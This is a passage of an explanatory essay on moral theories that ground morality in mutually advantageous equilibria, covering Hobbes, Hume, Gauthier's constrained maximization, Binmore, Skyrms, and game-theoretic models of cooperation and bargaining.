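# Morality as mutually advantageous equilibrium: Gauthier, Binmore and Skyrms

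## What the theories claim and the games they use

Some theories in moral philosophy trace moral rules to arrangements that benefit everyone who takes part. On this view, societies have rules about keeping promises or respecting property because people with different aims do better with such rules than without them, and because nobody gains by being the only one to break them. Versions of the idea appear in ancient Greek philosophy, and Thomas Hobbes and David Hume developed its modern forms in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

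Three recent authors have developed this idea using game theory, the mathematics of situations in which what each person gets depends on what the others do. David Gauthier, a philosopher, published *Morals by Agreement* in 1986. Ken Binmore, an economist, set out an evolutionary theory of fairness in books published between 1994 and 2005. Brian Skyrms, a philosopher of science, models how social norms can emerge in populations whose members inherit or learn successful behaviour. They disagree about much, including what such a theory is for.

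### The party who performs second

Suppose two people make a bargain and one of them has done his part. The other has the benefit and would only lose by doing hers. Why should she do it?

In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon states an early version of the problem. He tells Socrates that, in the common opinion, the best thing is to do wrong and escape punishment, and the worst is to suffer wrong with no power to retaliate. On this view, people who cannot both do wrong with impunity and avoid suffering it settle for laws and covenants as a compromise. Glaucon then tells of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. He says that a just man and an unjust man would behave alike if each had such a ring. If he is right, people keep the compromise only while they cannot safely break it, and somebody strong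 enough to resist the others would be mad to enter it.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes sets the problem in a world without government. Whoever performs first there has no assurance that the other will follow, because words alone are too weak to restrain ambition and greed. He therefore "does but betray himself to his enemy". Hobbes also introduces a character called the Foole, who accepts that people make covenants and that breaking them is called injustice, but asks whether breaking one might sometimes be reasonable, especially when the gain would put the breaker beyond anyone's power to hurt him.

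Hobbes narrows the question to cases where the other side has already performed or where some power can enforce performance, and answers that breaking a covenant in those cases is against reason. He argues that nobody survives a state of war without allies. A man who breaks his covenant in effect announces that he thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him, so no group will take him in or keep him except by mistake, and he cannot sensibly plan on other people's mistakes. If he gets away with it, he was lucky, and his choice was still unwise.

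This argument depends on odds, and it is a good one where others are likely to notice the breach and where the offender would lose more by exclusion than he gains by the breach. It is much weaker against somebody with Gyges' ring, who could cheat unseen. Hobbes replies that nobody can reasonably count on being in that position, but this leaves open what reason a person who could count on it would have to keep faith. Gauthier tries to give a better answer with his case for constrained maximization, a disposition to keep fair agreements even when cheating would be more advantageous.

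In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume describes two neighbouring farmers: "Your corn is ripe to-day; mine will be so to-morrow." Each would gain if both helped with both harvests. But the farmer who would have to help first expects no gratitude, so neither helps the other, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". Hume thinks it hopeless to cure people of selfishness, and looks instead for a way to redirect it. A farmer who expects to need help again next year has a motive to return this year's help, because he can foresee losing his neighbour's help if he refuses. Promises strengthen this motive, because anyone who says "I promise" exposes himself to the penalty of never being trusted again if he fails.

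Practices like this need no founding contract. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume calls them conventions. A convention, for him, is a sense of common interest that people express to one another and that leads each to regulate his conduct, expecting the others to do the same. Two men rowing a boat keep time by convention, without having promised each other anything. Languages and money developed in the same way. Hume admits that a single act of justice can be bad for the person who performs it, and even for the public, as when an honest man returns a fortune to a miser. But he argues that the scheme as a whole is worth having for every individual, because society would dissolve without it.

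That is a strong claim about the scheme, but it doesn't fully answer the Foole. Hume compares the whole system of rules with no system, while somebody tempted by a single safe theft compares the system with her theft in it and the system without. Hume grants that a person may have reason to wish the rules suspended for one occasion. He adds that self-interest explains why people set up the rules, while the approval they come to feel for those who follow them comes from sympathy with the public interest. He treats these as two separate questions, and much of the later debate depends on keeping them separate.

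### Three claims and who makes them

The theories in this tradition can support three claims of quite different strength. The explanatory claim is that people have moral rules, and mostly follow them, because such rules solve problems like the farmers'. The identity claim is that morality is the set of mutually advantageous arrangements that agents have reason to keep, so once someone has described those arrangements, there is nothing more to find out about right and wrong. The claim about reasons is that people have good reason to follow moral rules because doing so serves their own ends.

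The identity claim implies the claim about reasons, since it counts only arrangements that agents have reason to keep. Otherwise the three claims are independent. A biologist might explain why humans can count by citing its survival value, without implying that arithmetic is a set of facts about survival. Someone might also think that moral reasons are genuine in their own right and still want to show that a merely prudent person would do well to act morally. The philosopher Gregory Kavka pursued such a project, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* (1996, revised 2017).

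Gauthier tries to justify morality by deriving moral constraints from premises about rational choice that have no moral content. He asks what use a theory of morals could be unless it showed that its duties are "truly endorsed in each individual's reason", and he worries that people might otherwise fairly dismiss morality as a leftover from beliefs they no longer hold. But "were duty no more than interest, morals would be superfluous," he writes on the first page of his book. People could simply consult their interests instead. His thesis is that duty sometimes requires people to pass up the act that would benefit them most, and that a rational person will still do what duty requires.

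Of the three, Gauthier comes closest to the identity claim, since he holds that the moral rules are the ones rational people would agree to from a suitable starting point. But the agreements he most wants to defend are ones where a party could gain by cheating, so he is not saying that morality is whatever arrangement happens to be stable.

Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, quotes Gauthier's sentence to reject it. He argues that there are no moral certainties prior to society, and that the moral codes people live by are conventional understandings that keep a society's parts working together. He focuses on small matters, such as who goes through a door first or whose turn it is to wash the dishes, where people apply fairness norms so smoothly that they don't notice there was a problem to solve. He says that if human evolutionary history had gone differently, people would be using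 other norms and finding them just as solid.

This is nearly an identity claim about existing moral codes. Binmore describes what the codes are and how they came about, but he does not say that anybody ought to obey them. His account of why people do obey resembles Glaucon's. Members of foraging societies share food most of the time because their fellows would otherwise punish them, and they hoard it when they think they can get away with it. His advice to reformers is conditional. If they want a better social contract, they should work out when it makes sense for people to trust each other and try to bring about more such situations.

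Skyrms has the most limited aim. In the preface to *Evolution of the Social Contract*, he describes one tradition, which includes Hobbes and John Rawls, that asks what contract rational people would choose. He places himself with Hume and Rousseau in another, which asks how the existing implicit contract could have evolved and how it might continue to evolve. In *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, he uses "social contract" loosely to mean an assemblage of norms, where a norm is a convention backed by legal penalties or ordinary social pressure. His tools include replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies that do better than average become more common, whether through a genetic or a cultural process. In his Tanner Lectures, Skyrms adds that different contracts evolved in different circumstances, that the existing ones "are not altogether admirable", and that people can try to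 change them. Here he judges evolved contracts by a standard other than the fact that they evolved. So Skyrms makes the explanatory claim, and it is hard to see how he could hold that morality is identical with the arrangements evolution has produced.

Philosophers usually classify these views as contractarianism, which descends from Hobbes and holds that moral rules get their force from agreement among agents each pursuing their own ends. Its rival, contractualism, descends from Kant and holds that moral rules are those that can be justified to each person as an equal. Rawls and T. M. Scanlon are the standard modern contractualists. Contractualists assume that people already want to justify themselves to one another, so their theories presuppose some morality and work out the rest. Contractarians try to do without that assumption, which is harder but would impress a sceptic more if it succeeded.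 In *Contractarianism*, Moehler splits the field further and puts Hume, Binmore and Skyrms under "conventionalism", because they study the understandings that people actually reach instead of a hypothetical contract. He notes that conventions which everyone prefers to having none may still suit some people much better than others.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

Most of the argument relies on two small games. Binmore uses both, with the payoffs given here, and calls the players Adam and Eve. Without knowing the other's choice, each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Adam's payoff comes first in each cell.

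The Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Eve cooperates | Eve defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Adam defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stag Hunt:

| | Eve cooperates | Eve defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Adam defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers measure how well each outcome satisfies a player's aims, which don't have to be selfish or financial. If Adam cares about Eve's welfare, his numbers already reflect that, and if he cares enough, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

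A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Eve cooperates, Adam gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If she defects, he gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for him by one unit whatever Eve does. The same holds for her, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It gives each of them 1, though both would prefer the 2 they would get if they both cooperated.

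An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no one can gain unless someone else loses. Every outcome except mutual defection meets this test. An efficient outcome can still be unfair, as when one player gets 3 and the other nothing. That outcome is efficient because the player with nothing can gain only if the other gets less.

If Hume's farmers will never deal with each other again, they are in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma. A farmer who has already been helped gets 3 by staying at home and 2 by returning the help. The other farmer foresees this and doesn't help in the first place, so each gets 1.

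The Stag Hunt comes from a story of Rousseau's. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Here mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, since a hunter who leaves a loyal partner sees his payoff drop from 4 to 3. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since a hunter who goes after the stag alone sees his payoff drop from 2 to 0. Only mutual cooperation is efficient. Hume's rowers look more like players of this game, since neither gains by resting while the other rows.

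Whether Adam and Eve should hunt the stag depends on how much they trust each other. Suppose Adam thinks Eve will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating earns him 4*p* on average, and defecting earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Cooperating is better only if *p* is above two thirds, so at even odds he should chase the hare. Eve cannot settle the matter by telling him her plans. If she means to cooperate, his cooperation gets her 4 instead of 0, and if she means to defect, it gets her 3 instead of 2. Since she wants him to cooperate either way, she would tell him the same thing either way, and he learns nothing from it. Two sensible people can therefore keep getting 2 each even though both know they could get 4. Equilibrium selection is game theorists' name for the general problem of how a group settles on one equilibrium when several are available.

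Binmore gives two reasons to care about Nash equilibria. First, if a game has a uniquely rational solution, that solution must be an equilibrium, because a player who knew what the others would rationally do would be foolish not to make the best reply. Second, any evolutionary process that pushes behaviour towards higher payoffs can come to rest only at an equilibrium. The concept is therefore useful for studying both what rational agents would agree to and what blind adjustment would produce.

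The games also show that "mutually advantageous" and "equilibrium" are separate conditions. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is better for both players than mutual defection, but it is not an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, hunting hares is an equilibrium, but both players would be better off hunting stag together.

Much then depends on which game resembles moral life. Gauthier thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma does, so he needs an argument that cheating can be irrational even when it benefits the cheater. Binmore thinks this is the wrong game. He says the Prisoner's Dilemma is as unfavorable to cooperation as a game could be, and that a species whose whole social life had that structure would never have become social. Real people meet again, and by the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players in an indefinitely repeated game can sustain any outcome that gives each player at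 least the payoff the others can hold them down to. Binmore seems right that most human dealings are repeated, but the Foole was asking about the ones that aren't.

### Two baselines

An arrangement is mutually advantageous if each party does better than at some baseline, and theorists in this tradition disagree about which baseline to use. Hobbes compares life under the rules with a state of nature, while Binmore compares new rules with the ones people already have. The choice between the disagreement point and the no-interaction baseline matters even more when one party can hurt another. The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails, including any harm the others then do, and the no-interaction baseline is what each would have if the others were absent.

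The disagreement point and the no-interaction baseline are often the same. If a baker and a customer can't agree on a price, each goes home with what they had before, just as if the other did not exist. The two differ for a tenant whose upstairs neighbour plays the drums every evening. Suppose a quiet evening is worth 10 to the tenant and a noisy one 4. The neighbour offers to stop in return for a payment worth 3 to the tenant, which would leave the tenant with 7. That is 3 more than the tenant gets at the disagreement point, where the drumming goes on, but 3 less than at the no-interaction baseline, where there is no neighbour upstairs. So if the neighbour prefers the money to the drumming, the deal is mutually advantageous relative to the disagreement point but not relative to the no-interaction baseline.

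Measuring from the disagreement point lets people profit from their power to make others' lives worse. Rawls described the result as "to each according to his threat advantage". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* cites this as a standing worry about the whole approach. Gauthier tries to block this outcome with the Lockean proviso, a rule against bettering one's position by worsening another's.

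Hume illustrates the same difference with two cases. A badly wounded man promises a surgeon money for a cure, and another man promises money to a robber. Both act under pressure and prefer the deal to what happens if they refuse. But the wounded man would be no better off if the surgeon had never existed, while the robber's victim would be safe and still have his money. Hume thinks people hold the first man to his word and excuse the second because the public interest favours enforcing only the first kind of promise. Hobbes is stricter and says that someone who buys his freedom from a thief with a promise of money is bound to pay until the civil law releases him.

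## Gauthier's argument that keeping agreements is rational

Gauthier once thought that the Foole was right. In a 1967 paper he concluded that there is no non-moral reason for being moral. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) takes this back, writing "I was wrong", and outlines the argument he later developed in chapter VI of *Morals by Agreement*. He now concludes that a person who wants only to achieve her own ends should become someone who keeps fair agreements, even when she would get more by breaking them.

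Gauthier addresses the argument to an egoist, by which he means anyone who tries to achieve her own aims as fully as she can, whether or not those aims are selfish. He thinks most people come close to this in many of their dealings. In one of his examples, ten people can each buy a unit of a good that all ten then enjoy. A unit costs $5 and gives each of them a benefit worth $1. If everyone buys one, each spends $5 and receives $10. But each person gets only $1 back from his own $5, so he does better by keeping his money, whatever the others do. If all ten reason like this, nobody gets anything.

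Gauthier does not think this group's bad result shows that maximizing is irrational. Each of the ten can say that he did the best he could and that he is worse off because of what the other nine did. If he alone had paid, he would have lost $4. He might welcome a government that fined people for not paying, which was Hobbes's remedy, but a fine would change his costs, not his way of choosing. To show an individual maximizer that he is making a mistake, Gauthier has to show that the maximizer's own way of choosing leaves him worse off.

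### A choice between dispositions

Gauthier argues that people who are disposed to break agreements miss opportunities to cooperate. In the last harvest that Hume's two farmers share, one farmer's corn is ripe today and her neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. If he can see that she would stay at home tomorrow, he will not help her today, and each of them gets 1. If he can see that she is disposed to return help, he helps her and each of them gets 2. She still passes up 3 on the second day in order to get 2, but if she had been disposed to take the 3, he would not have helped her and she would have got 1.

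A straightforward maximizer, in Gauthier's terms, does whatever benefits her most on each occasion. A constrained maximizer keeps fair, mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to do the same, even when cheating would benefit her more. If she expects the other person to cheat, she defects, as a straightforward maximizer would. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, adds that the constrained maximizer cooperates only on terms that are close to fair and efficient. Unscrupulous partners could easily exploit someone who accepted any terms better than no cooperation.

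Gauthier starts from the premise that rational people do what best serves their ends. He applies this to the choice of a disposition, a standing way of making choices. He assumes that people have some power over which dispositions they acquire, and asks which one a person should want, given her ends.

Gauthier's next premise is that other people can partly see which disposition she has. In an earlier version of the argument, he seemed to assume they could see it perfectly. Derek Parfit, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed this out, and according to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier responded by introducing translucency. People are translucent if others can detect their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty.

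If people are translucent, constrained maximizers will often recognise one another and cooperate, and will often turn straightforward maximizers away. If the extra offers a constrained maximizer gets are worth more than the profits of cheating, she does better than she would as a straightforward maximizer, so it is rational for her to acquire the disposition to constrain herself. Gauthier adds that if it is rational to have this disposition, it is rational to act on it. Koons (1994) reduces the argument's requirements to two: everyone must be worse off when all are unjust than when all are just, and each participant must have a reasonably good chance of telling how the others make decisions.

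The argument does not depend on repeated dealings or on a reputation for honesty. Gauthier asks his readers to imagine that each person faces a situation like this exactly once in her life, and says that the argument still holds. He improves here on Hobbes, who relied on the danger that others would learn of the breach and shun the offender afterwards. Gauthier relies instead on what people can see about each other before anyone has carried out their part. If her neighbour can see beforehand that she would use a ring like Gyges', which hides what its owner does, the ring won't help her unless it also hides her character.

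### How well people must read each other

How visible do dispositions have to be? Dividing the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs in the first section by 3 gives 1 to someone who cheats a cooperator, 2/3 to each player when both cooperate, 1/3 to each when both defect, and 0 to the victim of a cheat. Suppose people meet in random pairs, and let

- *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population,
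- *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate, and
- *q* be the chance that a straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained one manages to exploit her.

When recognition fails in some other way, both players defect.

A constrained maximizer who meets another gets 2/3 with probability *p* and 1/3 otherwise, for an average of (1 + *p*)/3. If she meets a straightforward maximizer, she gets 0 with probability *q* and 1/3 otherwise, for an average of (1 − *q*)/3. A straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained one gets 1 with probability *q* and 1/3 otherwise, for an average of (1 + 2*q*)/3. If he meets another straightforward maximizer, he gets 1/3.

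Weighting these averages by how often each kind of meeting happens, constraint pays when

*r*(1 + *p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) > *r*(1 + 2*q*) + (1 − *r*).

This simplifies to *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, or

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, successful cooperation between two of them must be more than 3 times as likely as exploitation when one of them meets a cheat. If only a tenth are, it must be more than 11 times as likely. Even when almost everyone is a constrained maximizer, the ratio has to exceed 2. This fits Uzan-Milofsky's account, in which Gauthier uses the ratio *p*/*q* to measure translucency. Constrained maximizers can make some mistakes in recognising one another where they are common, but very few where they are rare.

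The exact numbers depend on the payoffs. If the payoff from mutual cooperation were 1/2 instead of 2/3, the gain from it would be half as large, and the ratio in an evenly divided population would have to exceed 6. The model also leaves out meetings in which one constrained maximizer trusts another who fails to trust her. Including them would slightly strengthen Gauthier's argument, because the two players would get 1 and 0, an average of 1/2, instead of the 1/3 each that the model assigns.

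A bigger gap is that Gauthier has no measurements of *p* and *q*. As Uzan-Milofsky complains, Gauthier explains in detail how the skill of spotting dispositions would help constrained maximizers, but says little about whether people have it or how they would develop it.

### Stable dispositions and unstable acts

Two constrained maximizers who cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma are not playing a Nash equilibrium. Either could raise her payoff from 2/3 to 1 by cheating. Their dispositions can still be in equilibrium with each other. Suppose that *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2. Adam and Eve each choose a disposition before they meet, and their average payoffs are then as follows, with Adam's first:

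| | Eve is constrained | Eve is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam is constrained** | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.27, 0.47 |
| **Adam is straightforward** | 0.47, 0.27 | 0.33, 0.33 |

If Eve is constrained, Adam gets 0.60 by being constrained too and 0.47 by being straightforward, so he has no reason to change. The two levels differ because Eve may notice if Adam becomes a different sort of person and stop cooperating with him, but she has no chance to respond if he stays the same sort of person until the last moment and then cheats.

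The table has a second equilibrium, in which both players are straightforward maximizers. A constrained maximizer among straightforward ones gets 0.27, while they get 0.33 from each other. The payoffs have the same order as those of the Stag Hunt, so Gauthier's argument turns a Prisoner's Dilemma between acts into a Stag Hunt between dispositions. With these values of *p* and *q*, constrained maximizers do better than straightforward ones only if more than a third of the population are already constrained.

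Gauthier concedes that the actual benefits of conditional cooperation depend on how well people can read each other and on how many cooperators there are. He claims only that its potential benefits follow from the logic of the situation. This is weaker than the conclusion he sometimes draws, that a rational person will choose to be a cooperator. The argument gives a person good reason to stay honest in a society where most people already are, but no reason to go first in Hobbes's state of nature.

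### Pretending to be constrained

An egoist who follows the argument this far may decide to pose as a constrained maximizer and cheat when the time comes. Gauthier accepts that pretence may sometimes be the best policy, but he denies that anybody has shown it always must be. Other people may be too good at detecting it, or the strain of keeping it up may be too great.

That is a fair reply, but it makes the case for honesty depend on how good people are at deceiving each other. A skilled pretender raises *q*. If pretenders were so convincing that constrained maximizers trusted them as often as they trusted one another, *p* and *q* would be equal, and constraint would never be the better strategy. Gauthier expects cooperators to get better at recognising each other because they have so much to gain from it, but pretenders also have a lot to gain from getting better at pretending, and he gives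 no reason to think that cooperators will improve faster.

Uzan-Milofsky raises a different problem, which is that a constrained maximizer who spots a cheat may be unable to retaliate against the cheat alone. Suppose some athletes agree not to take steroids, and one of them comes to suspect a rival of taking them. He can't take steroids against that rival while staying clean against everyone else, so suspecting one rival may be enough to make him break the agreement with them all.

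The ten people in Gauthier's example have the same difficulty. If seven of them pay $5 each, all ten get $7 each, including the three who pay nothing. The seven can withhold the benefit from the three only by giving it up themselves. The calculation with *p* and *q* works for pairs, where each person can decide how to treat the other, but it is much less useful for taxes and pollution, which Gauthier gives as examples of the problem he is trying to solve.

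### Whether a useful disposition makes its acts rational

Many critics accept that it can be advantageous to be a constrained maximizer, but deny that this makes the constrained act rational. Suppose an eccentric millionaire offers a fortune to anyone who spends a day unable to refuse a bet. A person who expected to lose a few thousand pounds might sensibly accept. The bets would still be bad, and it would be odd to call taking them rational just because the disposition that led to them was worth having.

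Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, explains that Parfit defends the general view behind this objection. On Parfit's account, a theory of rationality gives people an aim, such as making their own lives go as well as possible. Both acts and dispositions can be judged by how well they serve that aim, and the judgments may differ. A theory can therefore imply, without contradiction, that a person should acquire a disposition and that some of the acts it leads to are irrational, because acquiring the disposition and acting on it are two separate things to do.

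Gauthier replies that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, then her choices must be rational too. Darwall calls this the Inheritance Principle, since acts inherit their rationality from the disposition behind them. He compares the dispute to one in moral philosophy. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, often admit that someone who always calculated results would miss out on love and friendship, and so might produce worse results. Most of them don't see this as an objection to their theory, because they judge acts and characters separately. Kant, on Darwall's reading, starts with an ideal of the morally good person and uses it to work out which acts are right.

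The Inheritance Principle belongs with Kant's approach, but Gauthier selects the rational person's disposition by its payoff to her. Darwall therefore sees a tension in Gauthier's position: the reasons for starting with maximization may undermine the later case for limiting it. If payoffs determine which disposition Eve should have, Gauthier needs to explain why they no longer determine what she should do when she can safely cheat.

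MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, presses the point by asking what a disposition to constraint is. It might be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion, that makes a person cooperate whatever she wants at the time. Gauthier often writes as if it were, as when he says that a constrained maximizer may have to do things that leave her worse off than if she had never agreed to cooperate. But then her cooperation is not voluntary in the ordinary sense, nor is it rational by the standard Gauthier starts with, the fullest satisfaction of a person's present preferences. MacIntosh describes this as having "rationally causally configured oneself to behave irrationally".

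Alternatively, the disposition might be a preference. The constrained maximizer has come to want to cooperate with people who share that wish, and she wants this more than the proceeds of cheating. Her cooperation is then voluntary and rational, but she is maximizing with new preferences rather than constraining herself. Because her payoffs have changed, she is no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. MacIntosh thinks this is the better reading. It also suits Gauthier's reply to Glaucon in *Morals by Agreement*, where he says that a truly just person has feelings that move her to do what is just, and so would not behave like the unjust man if she had the ring.

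Gauthier considers the suggestion that conditional cooperation is just a more intelligent egoism. He replies that what matters is the principle a person adopts, whatever her reason for adopting it, and describes the choice to become a cooperator as "the egoist's last act as an egoist". In *Morals by Agreement* he adds that a fully rational being can reflect on her own standard of deliberation and change it. On this view, constraint is a change in how a person reasons from the same preferences, not a compulsion or a new taste.

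But somebody who can change her standard of deliberation once can do it again. After the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer would have reason, by her old standard, to drop the new one. MacIntosh grants that before the harvest she has good reason to want a disposition she can't drop, because otherwise her neighbour would not trust it. But this shows only that she would have welcomed being bound. Uzan-Milofsky objects that Gauthier has put morality into his premises. Gauthier defines a fully rational person as one who pursues mutual advantage over her own, and Uzan-Milofsky thinks such a person has already accepted an impartial limit on her interests.

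If MacIntosh is right, the argument still gives a prudent person a reason to acquire moral preferences, provided she can. This result would be useful to parents and teachers, but it falls short of Gauthier's thesis about duty, because someone who prefers to keep her agreements gives up nothing by keeping them.

### What the payoffs already include

Binmore thinks the argument fails before it reaches dispositions. Since the payoffs already reflect whatever Adam cares about, a payoff of 3 for cheating a cooperator and 2 for cooperating with her means he would rather cheat, and he has nothing left to deliberate about. Someone who would cooperate in that position has different payoffs and is therefore playing a different game.

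Gauthier rejects the assumption that a rational person's choices always reveal her preferences among outcomes. In a passage of *Morals by Agreement* that MacIntosh quotes, he proposes to restrict this assumption through "a choice about how to make choices". For Gauthier, the 3 and the 2 measure how Adam values the outcomes, and whether Adam should always choose to get the outcome he values most is a separate question.

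Binmore's objection is decisive if payoffs record what a player would choose, because rational cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma is then impossible by definition. But Adam can't work out from a definition what to do given his actual preferences, and Gauthier is free to use payoffs to represent something else. He can't, however, claim the authority of standard game theory for his conclusion. A game theorist can accept the whole calculation about dispositions as the analysis of a larger game, in which people first choose a visible character and then meet, and still hold that cheating is rational for anyone who remains free to do it.

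### Danielson's programmed agents

The philosopher Peter Danielson made Gauthier's dispositions more precise by writing them as computer programs. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), his agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma and can base their choices on each other's programs, which makes their dispositions fully visible. An unconditional cooperator cooperates with everyone. A conditional cooperator, the closest to Gauthier's constrained maximizer, cooperates with any agent that will cooperate with it.

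Danielson also describes a reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only when it must to get the other agent's cooperation. It cooperates with conditional cooperators and its own kind, who would defect if it did, but defects against unconditional cooperators, who cooperate regardless. On the payoffs used above, it gets 1 from each meeting with an unconditional cooperator, while a conditional cooperator gets 2/3. The two do equally well against the other kinds of agent. So if there are any unconditional cooperators, the reciprocal cooperator does better than the constrained maximizer by Gauthier's own test.

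A defender of Gauthier could reply that unconditional cooperators do badly wherever there are cheats, and that few will remain for anyone to exploit. Constrained maximizers might also refuse to cooperate with agents that exploit the trusting. If enough of them did, the reciprocal cooperator would lose its advantage, but they would have to give up profitable dealings with the exploiters, so the defender would need a further argument that this stricter disposition pays. Without one, the most profitable disposition includes taking advantage of people because they are too decent to retaliate, which most people would call a vice.

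### Gauthier's later view

According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier had abandoned several key points of *Morals by Agreement* by 1993, though he still believed in a contractarian morality. He also came to think that the Prisoner's Dilemma was the wrong place to start, and that a theory of rational cooperation had to deal with intentions, plans and trust over time.

Gauthier breaks with maximization most plainly in *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013). The paper begins with two similar games in which each person looks for their own best reply. This leads to an efficient outcome in the first game, as if by Adam Smith's invisible hand, but not in the second. Gauthier argues that when best replies lead to an inefficient outcome, rational people will instead cooperate to bring about one they have agreed on. A social contract sets the terms and coordinates their choices. In the later essays collected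 in *Rational Deliberation*, he says outright that the orthodox theory is mistaken and that cooperating is the rational choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In 1986 Gauthier argued that a maximizer would choose to become constrained, and that constrained acts inherit the rationality of that choice. His later theory doesn't need the second claim. Adam should cooperate with Eve because cooperating is his part in an efficient outcome that both could agree to, and he doesn't have to justify it as the product of a profitable disposition. This avoids MacIntosh's dilemma, since cooperation no longer has to be either a compulsion or a preference.

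However, efficiency alone doesn't single out mutual cooperation, because the outcome in which Adam cheats Eve is also efficient. Mutual cooperation differs in that it is also better for both of them than mutual defection. In games where several outcomes meet both conditions, the theory needs a standard for choosing among them, and Gauthier takes this from his account of what rational people would agree to.

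The change also weakens Gauthier's case against the egoist. In his 1983 lectures, he boasted that he could fight the egoist "on his own ground", while Plato and Kant had to attack the egoist's ideas of value or of reason. An egoist who reads the later essays can say that he maximizes and sees no reason to stop. He would be rejecting Gauthier's theory of rationality, and Gauthier could no longer show that he fails by the egoist's own standard. *The Gauthier Contract* (2017) adds the practical objection that even the revised contract is too far from real circumstances to give people as much guidance as Gauthier supposes.

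Sugden (2016), in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, connects constrained maximization with an older puzzle. In the game Hi-Lo, two players choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. Nearly everyone sees that they should choose High. But a player who looks only for her best reply should match the choice she expects from the other player, and this doesn't tell her what to expect. The economist Thomas Schelling, writing about similar games of pure coordination, and David Hodgson, writing about Hi-Lo, both held that players succeed by departing from the conventional principles of individually rational choice.

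In 1975 Gauthier disagreed with them and argued that coordination required no such departure. Sugden finds that constrained maximization, which does depart from those principles, has much in common with the analyses Gauthier had rejected. A constrained maximizer looks for a joint strategy that is good for everyone and does her part in it if she expects the others to do theirs. Two people who reasoned this way in Hi-Lo would both choose High. But a Hi-Lo player who expects her partner to choose High has no reason to do anything else, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma Adam gets more by cheating Eve even when he is certain she will cooperate.

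## The terms rational people would agree to, on Gauthier's account

A constrained maximizer cooperates only on terms that are close to fair, so Gauthier has to say which terms those are. He asks what rational people would agree to if they bargained over the terms of cooperation, each knowing their own talents and aims. He can't rely on existing moral opinion, because he is trying to derive morality from rational choice. He therefore needs a starting point for the bargaining and a rule that leads from there to a single outcome.

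### Three bargaining rules

Suppose Ada and Ben can pick twelve crates of apples by working together and none by working alone. A crate is worth one unit of utility to whoever takes it home, and they can divide crates as finely as they like. Ben's cellar has room for only six crates, and any others he took would rot. If *a* is Ada's gain and *b* is Ben's, they can reach any pair of gains (*a*, *b*) in which *a* + *b* is at most 12 and *b* is at most 6. If they fail to agree, they pick nothing and the outcome is (0, 0).

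Efficiency requires them to pick all the apples and waste none, and mutual advantage requires each of them to get something. Many divisions meet both conditions, including (11, 1), (8, 4) and (6, 6), and a bargaining rule picks one of them.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the baseline. For Ada and Ben this is (6, 6), where the product is 36, compared with 32 at (8, 4). The equal-gains rule, which selects the largest gains that are the same for both parties, also picks (6, 6).

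Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, starts from each person's claim, which is the most that person could hope for. Ada claims twelve crates and Ben claims six. The claims add up to 18, so at least one of them has to accept less than they claim. A person's relative concession is the amount she gives up from her claim, divided by the difference between her claim and the baseline. At (6, 6), Ada gives up 6 out of 12, a relative concession of 1/2, while Ben gives up nothing. At (10, 2), Ada concedes 1/6 and Ben concedes 2/3. The rule picks the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible, which here is (8, 4), where each concedes 1/3. With two people, the rule gives the same result as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could have got.

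Ann Cudd and Seena Eftekhari describe the reasoning behind the rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Contractarianism*. Each bargainer wants as much as she can get, but she also wants an agreement that the others will accept and keep, so she will accept her own concessions if they look reasonable next to theirs. Gauthier thinks the party facing the smaller relative concession has less ground for holding out and should give way.

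The rules differ on whether the size of Ben's cellar should matter. If it had room for twelve crates, all three would give (6, 6). Under the Nash solution, a smaller cellar changes nothing, because (6, 6) is still possible and the only outcomes removed are ones nobody was going to choose. Under Gauthier's rule, Ben loses two crates, because he now claims less to begin with and any given share therefore counts as a smaller concession. Ben could protest that he was asking for only half the apples. Ada could answer that an equal division would give him everything he can use and give her half of what she can. Neither seems to be making a mistake in reasoning, which counts against the view that rationality alone selects the rule.

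### Units of utility

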